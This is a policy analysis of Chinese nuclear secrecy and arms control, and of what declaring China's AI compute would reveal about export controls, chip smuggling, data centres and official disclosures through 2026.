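In *Keeping Pace with the Times*, the Chinese scholar Wu (2025) examined how the build-up affects arms control. He argued that China developed its own arms-control tradition as the weaker party in its nuclear relationships. The tradition's main aim, he wrote, is to protect military modernization, so China puts building weapons ahead of reassuring rivals and favors a high level of secrecy.

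American and Soviet arms control grew out of a mutual fear of surprise attack, which hotlines and launch notices helped to calm. China had little reason to think the United States feared a Chinese first strike, and the test bans had led it to see arms control as a way to hold China back.

Wu thought China's tradition of secrecy no longer suited a larger force. Foreigners now worry about how large the force will become. They also worry about weapons such as the DF-26, a missile that can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, because an opponent might mistake one for the other. American strategists are debating whether they need a bigger arsenal to deter China and Russia at the same time. Secrecy can therefore increase the threat it is meant to protect China from.

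His remedy was "nuclear learning", meaning that China should come to see a shared interest in preventing war and arms races. He thought limits on weapons were unrealistic while China's forces remained far smaller, but that transparency and other ways of reducing risk were possible. Unofficial and semi-official meetings had already trained many younger Chinese specialists and given missile officers experience of international discussions. The Pentagon stopped funding the semi-official meetings in 2019 because official talks were making no progress.

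Wu wrote that Chinese strategists are unlikely to accept a shared interest in reducing nuclear risks until they believe their forces can survive a first strike. He urged the United States to accept that China can retaliate and to show restraint in its own weapons and missile defenses. His proposal is hard to carry out because American planners cite China's silos as a reason to deploy more warheads. But the build-up may also create that shared interest, because both sides would gain from reassurance if Washington began to fear Chinese missiles in a crisis.

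### From New START to Shenzhen

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep to its main limits while the two countries negotiated a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). His secretary of state wanted a new kind of arms control that included China.

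China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in May that it was concerned about the treaty's expiry and urged Washington to consider the Russian offer. The end of the treaty leaves both larger powers free to add warheads, which could make China less secure. It also gives China a stronger reason to say that those two powers should act first. In April the ministry had called it "not fair, reasonable, or realistic" to ask China to join three-way disarmament talks at this stage.

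On November 19, 2026, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a short four-point declaration. Three of the points concern UN reform, petroleum products and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains no limits on weapons, no exchange of information and no date for a first meeting.

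The three countries had promised more in January 2022, together with Britain and France. In the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), the five used the same sentence about nuclear war and added that nuclear weapons should serve only for defense, deterrence and preventing war. They also set a world without nuclear weapons, "with undiminished security for all", as the ultimate goal. The Shenzhen declaration contains neither passage. The five have held regular talks on nuclear issues since 2010, but the talks have produced no concrete result on arms control.

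Still, the meeting was a departure from China's earlier position. In 2020 Fu had called it "ridiculous" to speak of the three largest nuclear-weapon states, but six years later Xi hosted the United States and Russia. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that those two countries must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. This omission is weak evidence that China has dropped the condition, since it can attend a dialogue on risks and still require the cuts before disarmament talks.

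Trump was more specific that morning, telling Fox News that the Chinese had offered to stop building nuclear weapons if the United States cut its own by 2,000. That deal would still leave the United States with more warheads than China. The only evidence for the offer is Trump's account of a private conversation. A freeze would also raise again the question of how many weapons China has, because other countries could not check that it had stopped at a certain level without knowing what the level was.

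### Is China selling its attendance?

Some observers think Beijing wants the talks mainly to gain concessions. Just before the summit, Feng (2026) argued in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* that China uses the promise of dialogue, and the threat to walk out, to win changes in American policy. He cited the talks that China suspended in 2024 and a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan that had been waiting for Trump's approval since January 2026.

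The suspension shows that China is willing to use talks as leverage. It is weaker evidence that the tactic works, because the United States had already made the sales. Trump may have delayed the newer package to keep Xi in talks, but he could also have done so for the sake of trade or other business with China. Chinese officials would instead describe the suspension as a refusal to discuss details while the United States damages the political relationship.

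The distinction affects what the United States would get for a concession. In Feng's account, the United States makes a concession to get a meeting, and China can ask for another before the next meeting. None of the meetings since 2023 has produced a warhead number. The arms register is a more encouraging precedent, because China resumed sending data after the United States dropped its entries on Taiwan.

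### Four explanations for the secrecy

China has become more open about missile tests, less open about plutonium, and no more open about the size of its arsenal. The simple prediction that China would become less secretive as it grew stronger has therefore been mostly wrong so far. There are four competing explanations for this.

The first is that China still fears for the survival of its weapons. Zhang, who used many Chinese-language sources, argued that this fear drives the build-up. In his account, China stopped expanding its force in the 1980s because it judged that being able to strike back at Soviet cities was sufficient. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as the main adversary, and the old force had almost no ability to retaliate against American targets. The South China Morning Post's *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses clear threat stability* reported that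 the two countries jointly warned in May 2026 about Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defense system.

The Strategist objected that Trump announced Golden Dome only in January 2025, years after the expansion began. Golden Dome therefore can't be the original cause, but China had complained about earlier American defenses, including in Fu's interview. If Zhang is right, Li's prediction has not had a fair test, because China has more weapons but is not confident they would survive an attack. The locations of its new silos are known, and Zhang saw continuing limits in its submarines and in the readiness of its forces. Fear that its weapons would not survive explains why China hides which silos are loaded, but it does much less to explain the missing ceiling or the plutonium reports.

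Those gaps fit better with an attempt to conceal how far the build-up will go. But China has not tried very hard to conceal the build-up itself. It built hundreds of silos in open desert, where other countries' satellites could see them, and paraded new nuclear missiles through Beijing in September 2025. China may also have no final number to hide. Zhang expects the size of the force to depend heavily on what the United States builds.

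A closed political culture could produce the same silence without any plan behind it. Tong Zhao, an expert on China's nuclear policy, has written that many senior Chinese officials and specialists know little about the country's nuclear strategy, according to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*. Diplomats can't disclose what they haven't been told, and this may have been Fu's situation in 2020. In 2023 Xi removed the two top leaders of the missile force and replaced them with officers from the navy and air force, and a purge gives those who remain a reason to say little. But this explanation is weakened by China's ability to open up when its leaders want it to, as it did with its chemical plants and its missile tests.

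The last possibility is that China is waiting until it is as strong as the United States. Clarke (2025), an Australian security scholar, suggested that China may consider arms control with Washington only once it reaches at least parity. This is hard to believe if parity means equal stockpiles. Even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the current American total, and if China added 100 a year, as the Pentagon's old projection implied, it could not catch up before about 2050. Trump's account of the Chinese offer is also evidence against it, since China would have settled for fewer warheads than the United States. Parity might instead mean that Washington accepts it cannot fight China without risking nuclear retaliation. This is close to the view of Zhao, who thinks Chinese leaders expanded the arsenal largely because they believed that apparent weakness invited American pressure.

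| Explanation | What it predicts next |
|---|---|
| Fear for survival | China says more about totals if its submarines and mobile missiles become safer and American missile defenses stay limited. It keeps locations secret either way. |
| Concealing the build-up | China gives figures, and perhaps resumes its plutonium reports, only when growth slows or stops. |
| Closed political culture | American concessions change little. New information comes from parades, leaks or a sudden decision by Xi. |
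| Waiting for parity | China attends talks but accepts no limits and gives no numbers until it considers itself an equal. |

More than one of these explanations can be true. The evidence for fear for survival is strongest where secrecy protects particular missiles and weakest where China refuses to publish even a rough maximum for its arsenal. If the United States agreed to limit its missile defenses and China still refused to publish that maximum, the other three explanations would become more likely.

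## 2022 to 2026: what a compute declaration would reveal about China

China is well behind the United States in compute, as it is in nuclear weapons. But the United States can use trade rules to limit China's compute, though not its nuclear arsenal, and since October 2022 it has been blocking sales of AI chips and the machines that make them. How much a declaration would hurt China therefore depends mainly on what American officials could do with each item in it.

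### How far China trails

Epoch AI's estimated shares, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, include the chips China makes itself. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported from the same data that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026 and that China has about 18% of the chips by number. 何 wrongly described Epoch as part of the University of Washington, which is a reason for some caution about these figures. If they are right, the average AI chip in China has about half the processing power of the average chip elsewhere.

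An older comparison gives China a larger share. In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that China had 15% of the performance of the world's AI clusters and the United States had about three-quarters. The older figure covers clusters that researchers had identified and the newer one covers chips, so the difference between them doesn't show that China's share has fallen by a third.

Chinese experts use higher numbers. Global Times reporter Li (2026) wrote in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put China at 21% of global computing capacity and the United States at 46%. Wu seems to have meant computing of all kinds, and his figures are close to each country's share of data center power. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, counted more than 24 gigawatts of data centers in China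 and 56 in the United States, which works out to about 22% and 50% of the world total. China thus has over two-fifths as much data center capacity as the United States but only about a seventh as much AI compute, because it is short of chips rather than buildings or electricity.

The uncertainty is easiest to see in the count of shipments that ChinaTalk published in April 2026.

| Where the compute comes from | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
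|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

Without the rented capacity, the total is about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide, which fits Epoch's 10%. The low ends of the first three ranges add up to 1.1 million and the high ends to 3.0 million, so China's share could be from 6% to 15%. Even 15% would leave China far behind. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

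### The controls and the ways around them

The United States based its first rules on a chip's arithmetic performance and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had about the same arithmetic performance as the restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly. Washington restricted those too in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic performance.

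Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the ChinaTalk analyst thought an H20 might be better than an H100 at running finished models, because it moves data in and out of memory quickly. A declaration in H100-equivalents would therefore understate what these chips can do.

The controls also hold back Chinese factories. China can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC. Somala and Bye estimated in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 to Nvidia's 6 million, and that Huawei's best chip has a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. By those estimates, Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much compute as Huawei.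 Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

Chinese developers are buying more of these weaker chips anyway. In the first half of 2026 Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China, 86% more than a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% to 678,000. The figures come from the market research firm IDC, via Reuters and AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026).

Developers also rent computing power abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. Everlyn and colleagues expect the data center capacity that China's largest cloud companies lease overseas to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. That figure doesn't include the hundreds of thousands of chips they rent from Western cloud companies.

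Beijing has restricted the supply as well. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). The Chinese government had let some H200s into the mainland but had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, so the stockpile equals about a third of the compute ChinaTalk counted on Chinese soil. American controls therefore don't explain the whole gap. A declaration would also need a rule for chips that are in Chinese territory but that mainland companies can't yet use.

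### The declaration, item by item

The table covers seven things that China might declare. The last column is inference.

| Item | What outsiders know | What they would learn | How Washington could use it | Likely effect on China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total chips | Estimates spanning a factor of nearly three | The size of the gap | To argue for tighter or looser controls | Loss or gain, depending on the number |
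| Domestic and foreign chips | Legal purchases well, smuggling poorly | How many restricted chips got in, and which models | To pursue sellers and require location checks | Loss |
| Factory output and yield | Rough output, little about yield | Which step or material holds production back | To restrict that step or material | Large loss |
| Data center locations | Many sites, including very large ones | Small, military or overlooked sites | To sanction operators or, at worst, plan sabotage | Small loss for known sites, larger for hidden ones |
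| Largest cluster | Estimates spanning a factor of four | The largest training run China could attempt on one site | To judge how close China is to the best American models | Loss or gain, depending on the size |
| Capacity rented abroad | Very little | Who rents, from whom and how much | To extend controls to cloud services | Large loss |
| Uses | Very little | The split between research, customer service and military work | To sanction some users or relax about others | Depends on the uses |

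Chinese officials have already published national compute totals in units other than chips. A total chip count would give American enforcers nothing to act on directly, because it wouldn't identify a seller, a factory or a route. It would matter mainly in the debate over whether export controls are working.

American companies report their sales, so Washington already knows roughly how many chips China bought legally. The sensitive part of a declaration would be the list of chip models. For example, Nvidia has never had permission to sell its B200 in China, so any B200 that China declared on its own soil would be evidence of a breach of US export controls.

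Information that China released for other reasons has already exposed some of this trade and helped foreigners find gaps in the export controls. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared the two countries' records and found that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, along with trade and corporate data, to trace restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities and through Southeast Asia.

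A Chinese figure for smuggled chips would also help Washington decide how much to spend on stopping the smuggling. American policymakers are considering location verification, which means checking where a chip physically is. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, includes an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The case for checking every exported chip would be much stronger if China declared a million, whereas chip companies could more easily argue that the checks weren't worth the cost if it declared 50,000.

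**Factory output and yield.** Yield is the share of the chips on a silicon wafer that work. Output depends on it directly:

working chips = wafers × chips per wafer × yield

Suppose that each wafer holds 60 chips. A company could make 1.5 million working chips from 50,000 wafers with a yield of 50%, or from about 83,000 wafers with a yield of 30%. (These wafer and yield figures are invented.) An outsider who knows only the output can't tell which is the case. At 50%, the factory has learned to make the chip and mostly needs more machines. At 30%, it could raise output by two-thirds without any new machines by improving its yield to 50%. Washington might restrict new machines in the first case, and spare parts, inspection tools and foreign engineers in the second.

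Memory chips are another weak point. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. If China declared its memory supplies, it would reveal how soon a shortage might begin and how long a stockpile could delay it. China has more to lose from disclosing this than almost any other item, because its factories are its best hope of escaping the controls.

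Outsiders have found many of China's data centers. Everlyn and colleagues track more than 1,000 facilities belonging to over 60 operators. But knowing where a building is doesn't tell them what is inside it, and published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15.

The Huawei campus at Horinger, near Hohhot, shows how much outsiders can learn without a declaration. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) ruled out powerful AI chips in the northern zone because the buildings there have few cooling towers. They used the cooling equipment on four other buildings to estimate that those buildings hold 286 megawatts of computing equipment. But they had to guess which chips were in the racks, based on Huawei's sales and an assumption that chips go into service four months after they are sold. A declaration of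 the chips at each site would therefore give outsiders much more information than a list of addresses.

Cottier and Bye estimate that the working chips at Horinger have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s (range 36,000 to 141,000). They reviewed several of the largest Chinese sites and thought only two others were likely to match or slightly exceed it. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger.

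This item matters because developers train the most advanced models on very large groups of connected chips. If China declared a cluster three times the size of Horinger, American officials would worry more about its next models. If its largest cluster really had 36,000 chips, they might worry less, but they would also have a strong argument that the controls were working. A declaration would also have to define "cluster," since a developer may be able to split a training run between several sites.

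If China declared the compute it rents abroad, it would disclose something that American companies already know but their government may not. The ChinaTalk analyst asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, which is so wide that it mostly reflects how little outsiders know.

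People also disagree about how useful this capacity is to China. The ChinaTalk analyst doubted that Chinese developers could use it for large-scale training, because of delays in sending data over long distances. A reader replied that such delays shouldn't stop anyone from training a model abroad and that Chinese rules on exporting user data were probably the bigger obstacle. The reader seems right about the delays, at least if all the chips in a training run are in the same foreign data center.

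Declaring rented compute is riskier for China than declaring smuggled chips, because renting is mostly legal. Smuggling is already banned, so Washington can only enforce the ban more strictly, but it could restrict renting with a new law or regulation. A large declared figure would give Congress a reason to do so. Silence offers China limited protection, though, because Washington could get much of the information by requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

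Outsiders know least about what the chips are used for. ChinaTalk's estimate from workloads describes that method as less precise than counting chips. A declaration of uses might show that most of the chips answer questions for ordinary customers. It could also show how much compute the armed forces use.

Washington has justified the controls partly by the military uses of AI. Credible evidence that a data center does civilian work would weaken that justification for the chips inside it. But a chip can switch from civilian to military work without moving, so American officials would need continuing access to believe that the work was still civilian.

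### Where the nuclear comparison fails

China does not need its AI chips to survive a first strike in order to deter one, because they are not a retaliatory force. Hiding one more missile might save the whole deterrent, since a single surviving missile can destroy a city. Hiding one more data center saves very little, because it can do only its own share of the work. If only Horinger survived, China would keep 4% or 5% of the compute on its soil.

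Data centers are also harder to hide than mobile missiles, which can leave their garrisons. A campus like Horinger can't move, and satellites can see the heat it gives off. China can conceal the chips much more easily than the building, just as it can hide which of its silos hold missiles but not the silos themselves.

A declaration of compute would go out of date sooner than a warhead count. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If China's stock grew even a fraction as fast, a January figure would be a poor guide by December. A single declaration would therefore expose China and reassure the United States only briefly, so any lasting agreement would need regular updates.

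The fear of "technical lagging" that Li Bin described applies better to compute declarations, because a low declared total would publicly confirm that China lacks an important technology. The total alone would not show an enemy how to attack.

The biggest difference between warheads and AI chips is that China depends on the United States and its allies for part of its chip supply. Because China makes its own warheads, the United States could exploit most weaknesses in its nuclear force only in a crisis or a war, whereas it could exploit a weakness in the chip supply at any time by changing an export rule. A new export rule would do China far less harm than a disarming nuclear strike, but it is also far more likely, and the United States has issued several since 2022. It is fairly safe to infer that Beijing's main worry about declaring compute would be economic, because the declaration would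 show where export controls are working and where they are being evaded.

### If states threaten to sabotage AI projects

Locations would matter more if governments planned to attack each other's AI projects. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of the data company Scale AI, expected something like this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that if one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might start with covert interference and go on to cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers. Fear of this would discourage every state from racing for dominance. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

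A saboteur who wants to delay a single project has to find only the cluster training the model, so an address is worth more to them than to an attacker who wants to destroy a whole country's compute. But many of the largest sites are already known, and a saboteur would probably gain more from what inspectors see inside them, such as the power connections, cooling controls and network layout. Coe and Vaynman modeled this trade-off.

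The most likely target of such sabotage is the country closest to dominance, which in compute is the United States. American compute is also more concentrated. One successful attack on Colossus 2 would remove more than 1.1 million H100-equivalents, over half of what ChinaTalk counted on Chinese soil. If the two countries exchanged the locations of their compute, China might therefore gain as much as it lost, though it can find the largest American sites without a treaty.

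China would have more to fear if its developers took the lead, or if Washington suspected a secret project. In the second case, secrecy might not protect China, because an adversary that couldn't tell which site held the project might attack several.

### Declaring 1.2 million or 2.8 million

Suppose Washington believes that China has between 1 and 3 million H100-equivalents on its own soil, which is about the range that ChinaTalk's figures allow. Suppose also that it trusts ChinaTalk's medians for legal purchases and Chinese-made chips, which together come to 1.36 million. Any total that China declares then implies a figure for smuggling:

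smuggled chips = declared total − legal purchases − Chinese-made chips

| | China declares 1.2 million | China declares 2.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Implied smuggling, using the medians | −0.16 million | 1.44 million |
| Implied smuggling, using the full ranges for the other two | 0.25 million at most | 1.1 to 1.8 million |
| Increase in China's stock from 600,000 more H200s | 50% | 21% |
| Size compared with OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 | 0.7 times | 1.6 times |

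The number of smuggled chips cannot be negative, so if China declared 1.2 million chips, Washington would have to conclude that Chinese factories had made fewer than it thought, that many chips had broken down, or that the declaration was false. Even the most generous reading allows for only 250,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, which is below Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

If American officials believed the figure, those who favor tight controls would say the policy had worked. They would also have a new argument against selling China more chips, because 600,000 H200s would increase its stock by half. Their opponents could answer that a country so far behind needs no further restrictions. But both sides would know how badly China needed the chips, and Beijing would have less power to bargain for them.

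If China declared 2.8 million H100-equivalents, Washington would have to account for about 1.4 million that it never licensed and that Chinese companies apparently didn't make. Some might be Huawei chips that outsiders had missed. The rest would point to smuggling on about twice the scale of Epoch's median estimate of 660,000. Officials would have good reason to demand location checks and pressure Malaysia and other transit countries.

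Beijing would hope for Washington to conclude instead that the controls had failed and were only costing American companies sales. Washington has reacted both ways before. When Nvidia got around the first rules with the A800 and H800, Washington tightened them within about a year. Later it approved some sales of the more powerful H200.

China would care a great deal about what a treaty counted, because the definition matters as much as the number. If the 2.8 million included a million rented abroad, as in ChinaTalk's own total, implied smuggling would fall to about 400,000. American attention would then turn from smugglers to cloud companies.

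A declared total near 2 million would cause the least trouble, because it is in the middle of what Washington already expects. A government that wanted to deceive would choose a number like that for the same reason, so American officials would have little cause to trust it without verification.

This also explains why other governments can't infer from China's silence that its compute figure is low, as they could under unraveling. Either a high or a low figure can bring tighter controls.

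### Reasons to show strength

A state that is behind sometimes wants others to see what it has. In late August 2026, Li, a Global Times reporter, toured Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou. The newspaper called it China's first fully homegrown AI cluster with 100,000 chips. A conference in Shanghai had already hosted an exhibition about it in July. Li's *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (2026) describes a hall of only about 2,000 square meters that could meet 5% to 10% of China's domestic demand for AI output if it were used for nothing else.

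Even this publicity revealed some information. If the claim is accurate, meeting all of that demand would take 1 to 2 million such chips.

Deterrence is one possible motive for such displays. If Chinese leaders believe that apparent weakness invites pressure, they may want Washington to think that China can keep up regardless of the controls. They would benefit if American officials overestimated China's compute, at least until those officials used the estimate to justify new restrictions.

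Sales are another reason to disclose. Huawei has published its plans for future chips and presented a faster version at its annual conference in September 2026. Customers will want evidence that large groups of its chips work together, and an inspected cluster would be better evidence than an advertisement. But disclosure might also worry those customers by showing how few chips Huawei can make.

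China could also use its domestic production to argue that the controls have backfired. Huawei's growing sales and Beijing's reluctance to allow H200 imports both fit the claim that China no longer needs American chips. A full declaration would complicate that claim by showing how much of China's computing still depended on foreign, smuggled or rented chips.

This is an inference, but China would probably find it easiest to declare its homegrown chips and its largest clusters. It would have much stronger reasons to leave out factory yields, smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad, which would most help Washington decide where to tighten the rules.

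## 2023 to December 2026: what China has disclosed and agreed on AI

China already publishes some of what a compute declaration would contain. Officials announce a national compute total every few months, and companies advertise their chips and clusters. No treaty requires this, so what they publish and leave out is good evidence of what Beijing would be comfortable declaring.

### National totals

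In August 2025 Xiong Jijun, a vice minister of industry and information technology, told a conference in Datong that China's "intelligent" computing power, the kind used for AI, had reached 788 EFLOPS by the end of June (Huanqiu, *2025中国算力大会*, 2025). One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. The ministry's latest total, for the end of September 2026, was 2,592 EFLOPS, 146% more than a year earlier (Zhou and Zhao, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, 2026).

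The ministry also publishes its plans, including a target of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). Meeting that target would take growth of about 37% a year, far below the current rate. Officials have also said roughly where the computing power is. Hu Jianbo, who heads the National Institute of Data Development, said nearly 90% of it is in eight national hubs (Internet Info Agency, 2026).

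The totals are hard to interpret, though. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), citing the same ministry, put the total at only 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, about a ninth of what Xiong announced for six months later. China can't have installed that much equipment in half a year, so the ministry probably changed how it counts, though this is an inference. Government bodies also disagree on the total for June 2026, which the ministry put at 2,185 EFLOPS and Hu at 2,400.

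A total in EFLOPS also depends on how precise the calculations are. An H100 can do about 989 trillion calculations per second with 16-bit numbers, and twice as many with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. The official total in H100-equivalents therefore depends on which precision the ministry meant. The March figure in the table comes from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

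| Official total | H100-equivalents if it counts 16-bit calculations | H100-equivalents if it counts 8-bit calculations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,882 EFLOPS (March 2026) | 1.9 million | 0.95 million |
| 2,592 EFLOPS (September 2026) | 2.6 million | 1.3 million |

The 16-bit reading of the March total is very close to ChinaTalk's count of about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on Chinese soil. If that reading is right, the Chinese government has already announced a number that outsiders would consider roughly accurate. The match could also be a coincidence, since the ministry may have included older chips that ChinaTalk left out, or missed some that ChinaTalk counted.

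On the same reading, subtracting ChinaTalk's medians for legal purchases and Chinese-made chips leaves about 540,000 H100-equivalents that might have been smuggled. Those medians are uncertain enough that the figure could be hundreds of thousands higher or lower.

Officials present the totals as achievements but don't hide that China is behind. For example, *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), from the Chinese trade promotion body CCPIT, reported the National Data Administration's figure for the end of 2025. The totals omit information that would be more useful to a rival, including the share of foreign chips, the share of capacity in use, and anything about the armed forces.

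### What companies reveal

The AI developer DeepSeek has published some of the most detailed information on Chinese compute. In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, the company said it had trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days of continuous use. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost $5.6 million. The company noted that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

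DeepSeek was showing how few chips it needed, which is a strength. It did not say how many it had in total, and 2,048 H800s are only about 0.1% of ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole country. Still, OpenAI had revealed less when it released GPT-4 in 2023. It declined to publish the hardware or the training compute, citing competition and safety. In this case, the company in the stronger country was more secretive. A company that is catching up can win users and recruits by publishing its methods, but publishing mostly helps a leader's competitors.

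In September 2025, Huawei announced new AI chips for each year through 2028, along with the Atlas 950, a system that links 8,192 of them. It advertised the system's combined speed as 8 EFLOPS with 8-bit numbers. Dividing that speed by the number of chips shows that each is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. The advertised figures therefore reveal a weakness, but they don't cover factory yields or how many systems Huawei can build.

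Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, in June 2025 that Huawei's individual chips were still a generation behind American ones and that the company made up for this by connecting many chips together. His admission counts against the idea that China shows only its strengths. Ren may have wanted to lower expectations at home, or to persuade Washington that Huawei was not worth further restrictions.

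Nearly every major computing vendor at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026 showed a supernode, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). Huawei's Atlas 950 and the Sugon 8000 cluster were both on display. The United States put Huawei and Sugon on its trade blacklist in 2019, so they have less to lose from American attention than a company that still depends on Nvidia chips or American cloud services.

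### The supercomputer ranking

China has also stopped disclosing some of its computing power. Chinese machines held first place from 2013 to 2017 in the Top500, a voluntary ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. American officials noticed. In 2015 they blocked the sale of Intel chips for upgrading the leading Chinese machine, and in 2019 and 2021 they blacklisted more Chinese supercomputer builders and research centers.

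China responded to the 2015 restrictions by entering a faster machine in the ranking in 2016, built with Chinese processors. But it has not entered its newest top machines since about 2021, when Western specialists came to believe it had at least two fast enough to rank at or near the top. Jack Dongarra, one of the ranking's founders, has said publicly that China has such machines and does not submit them.

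Chinese laboratories disclosed their computing power voluntarily, then stopped after the United States used trade rules against the leading ones. The usual explanation is that they feared more sanctions. The timing fits, but China has not confirmed it. If the explanation is correct, this is the closest precedent for a compute declaration. The ranking probably did limited damage, since American officials could identify the main centers without it.

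Supercomputers of this kind mostly run scientific and military simulations, which need more precise calculations than AI does, so their scores can't be compared with the ministry's totals. South China Morning Post's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) explains that the Chinese totals count simpler calculations than the Top500 does, so at least part of the 6,000-fold gap comes from the difference in units.

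### The Nvidia summons

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced that it had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. American lawmakers had proposed in May that advanced chips sold abroad be able to report their location. The regulator cited such proposals and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. It ordered the company to explain itself and hand over documents.

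The regulator offered no technical evidence with its announcement. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and a few days later it published an article in which its head of security argued that a hidden off switch would help hackers.

The summons may have had as much to do with trade as with security. Washington had agreed only about two weeks earlier to let H20 sales resume, and in the following months Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip. A security scare helped Huawei sell more of its own chips. But the concern had some basis, because members of Congress were openly proposing to put tracking into the chips.

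The proposal also had none of the features common to the inspection arrangements China accepted. The United States would have tracked chips in China without China tracking anything in the United States. No international body would have acted as an intermediary, and China would have received nothing in return except chips it was already allowed to buy. Beijing's hostility to the proposal is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a reciprocal treaty.

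It suggests that China would object to some verification methods more than others. A chip that continuously reports its location gives its owner no chance to prepare for an inspection or refuse one. The regulator also treated tracking and remote shutdown as parts of the same threat. A government might accept a device that only reports, but it would need to be sure the device could do nothing else, which would be hard to confirm in a chip designed by its rival's leading company.

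China's State Council Information Office wrote in the cybersecurity passage of its 2025 white paper that countries have the right to exercise jurisdiction over the information infrastructure, resources and data on their territory, and to protect their systems from interference. This presumably covers data centers. The principle still allows inspections with China's consent, which it has given for its chemical plants.

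### The draft export controls of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, AI agents and computing clusters. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers.

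These rules would limit the transfer of know-how but would not stop officials from announcing how much compute China has. They might complicate inspections, because an inspector who studied how a Chinese cluster connects its chips could learn something that the final rules restrict, and might need a license or an exemption. This is an inference, since the draft deals with exports and no such inspection exists.

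The controls also weaken Chinese diplomats' long-standing objection to countries that restrict technology in the name of security, because China would now be doing the same. Beijing can answer that it is responding to American restrictions.

### What officials say about governing AI

China's official statements on AI are mostly about intentions. In the 2025 white paper, the State Council Information Office wrote that people must keep control of weapons that use AI, that China will not join an AI arms race, and that an international framework should include all countries. It also said China wants to remove "deliberately created sci-tech barriers", which must refer at least partly to American export controls. The white paper's passage on AI does not mention compute, declarations or verification.

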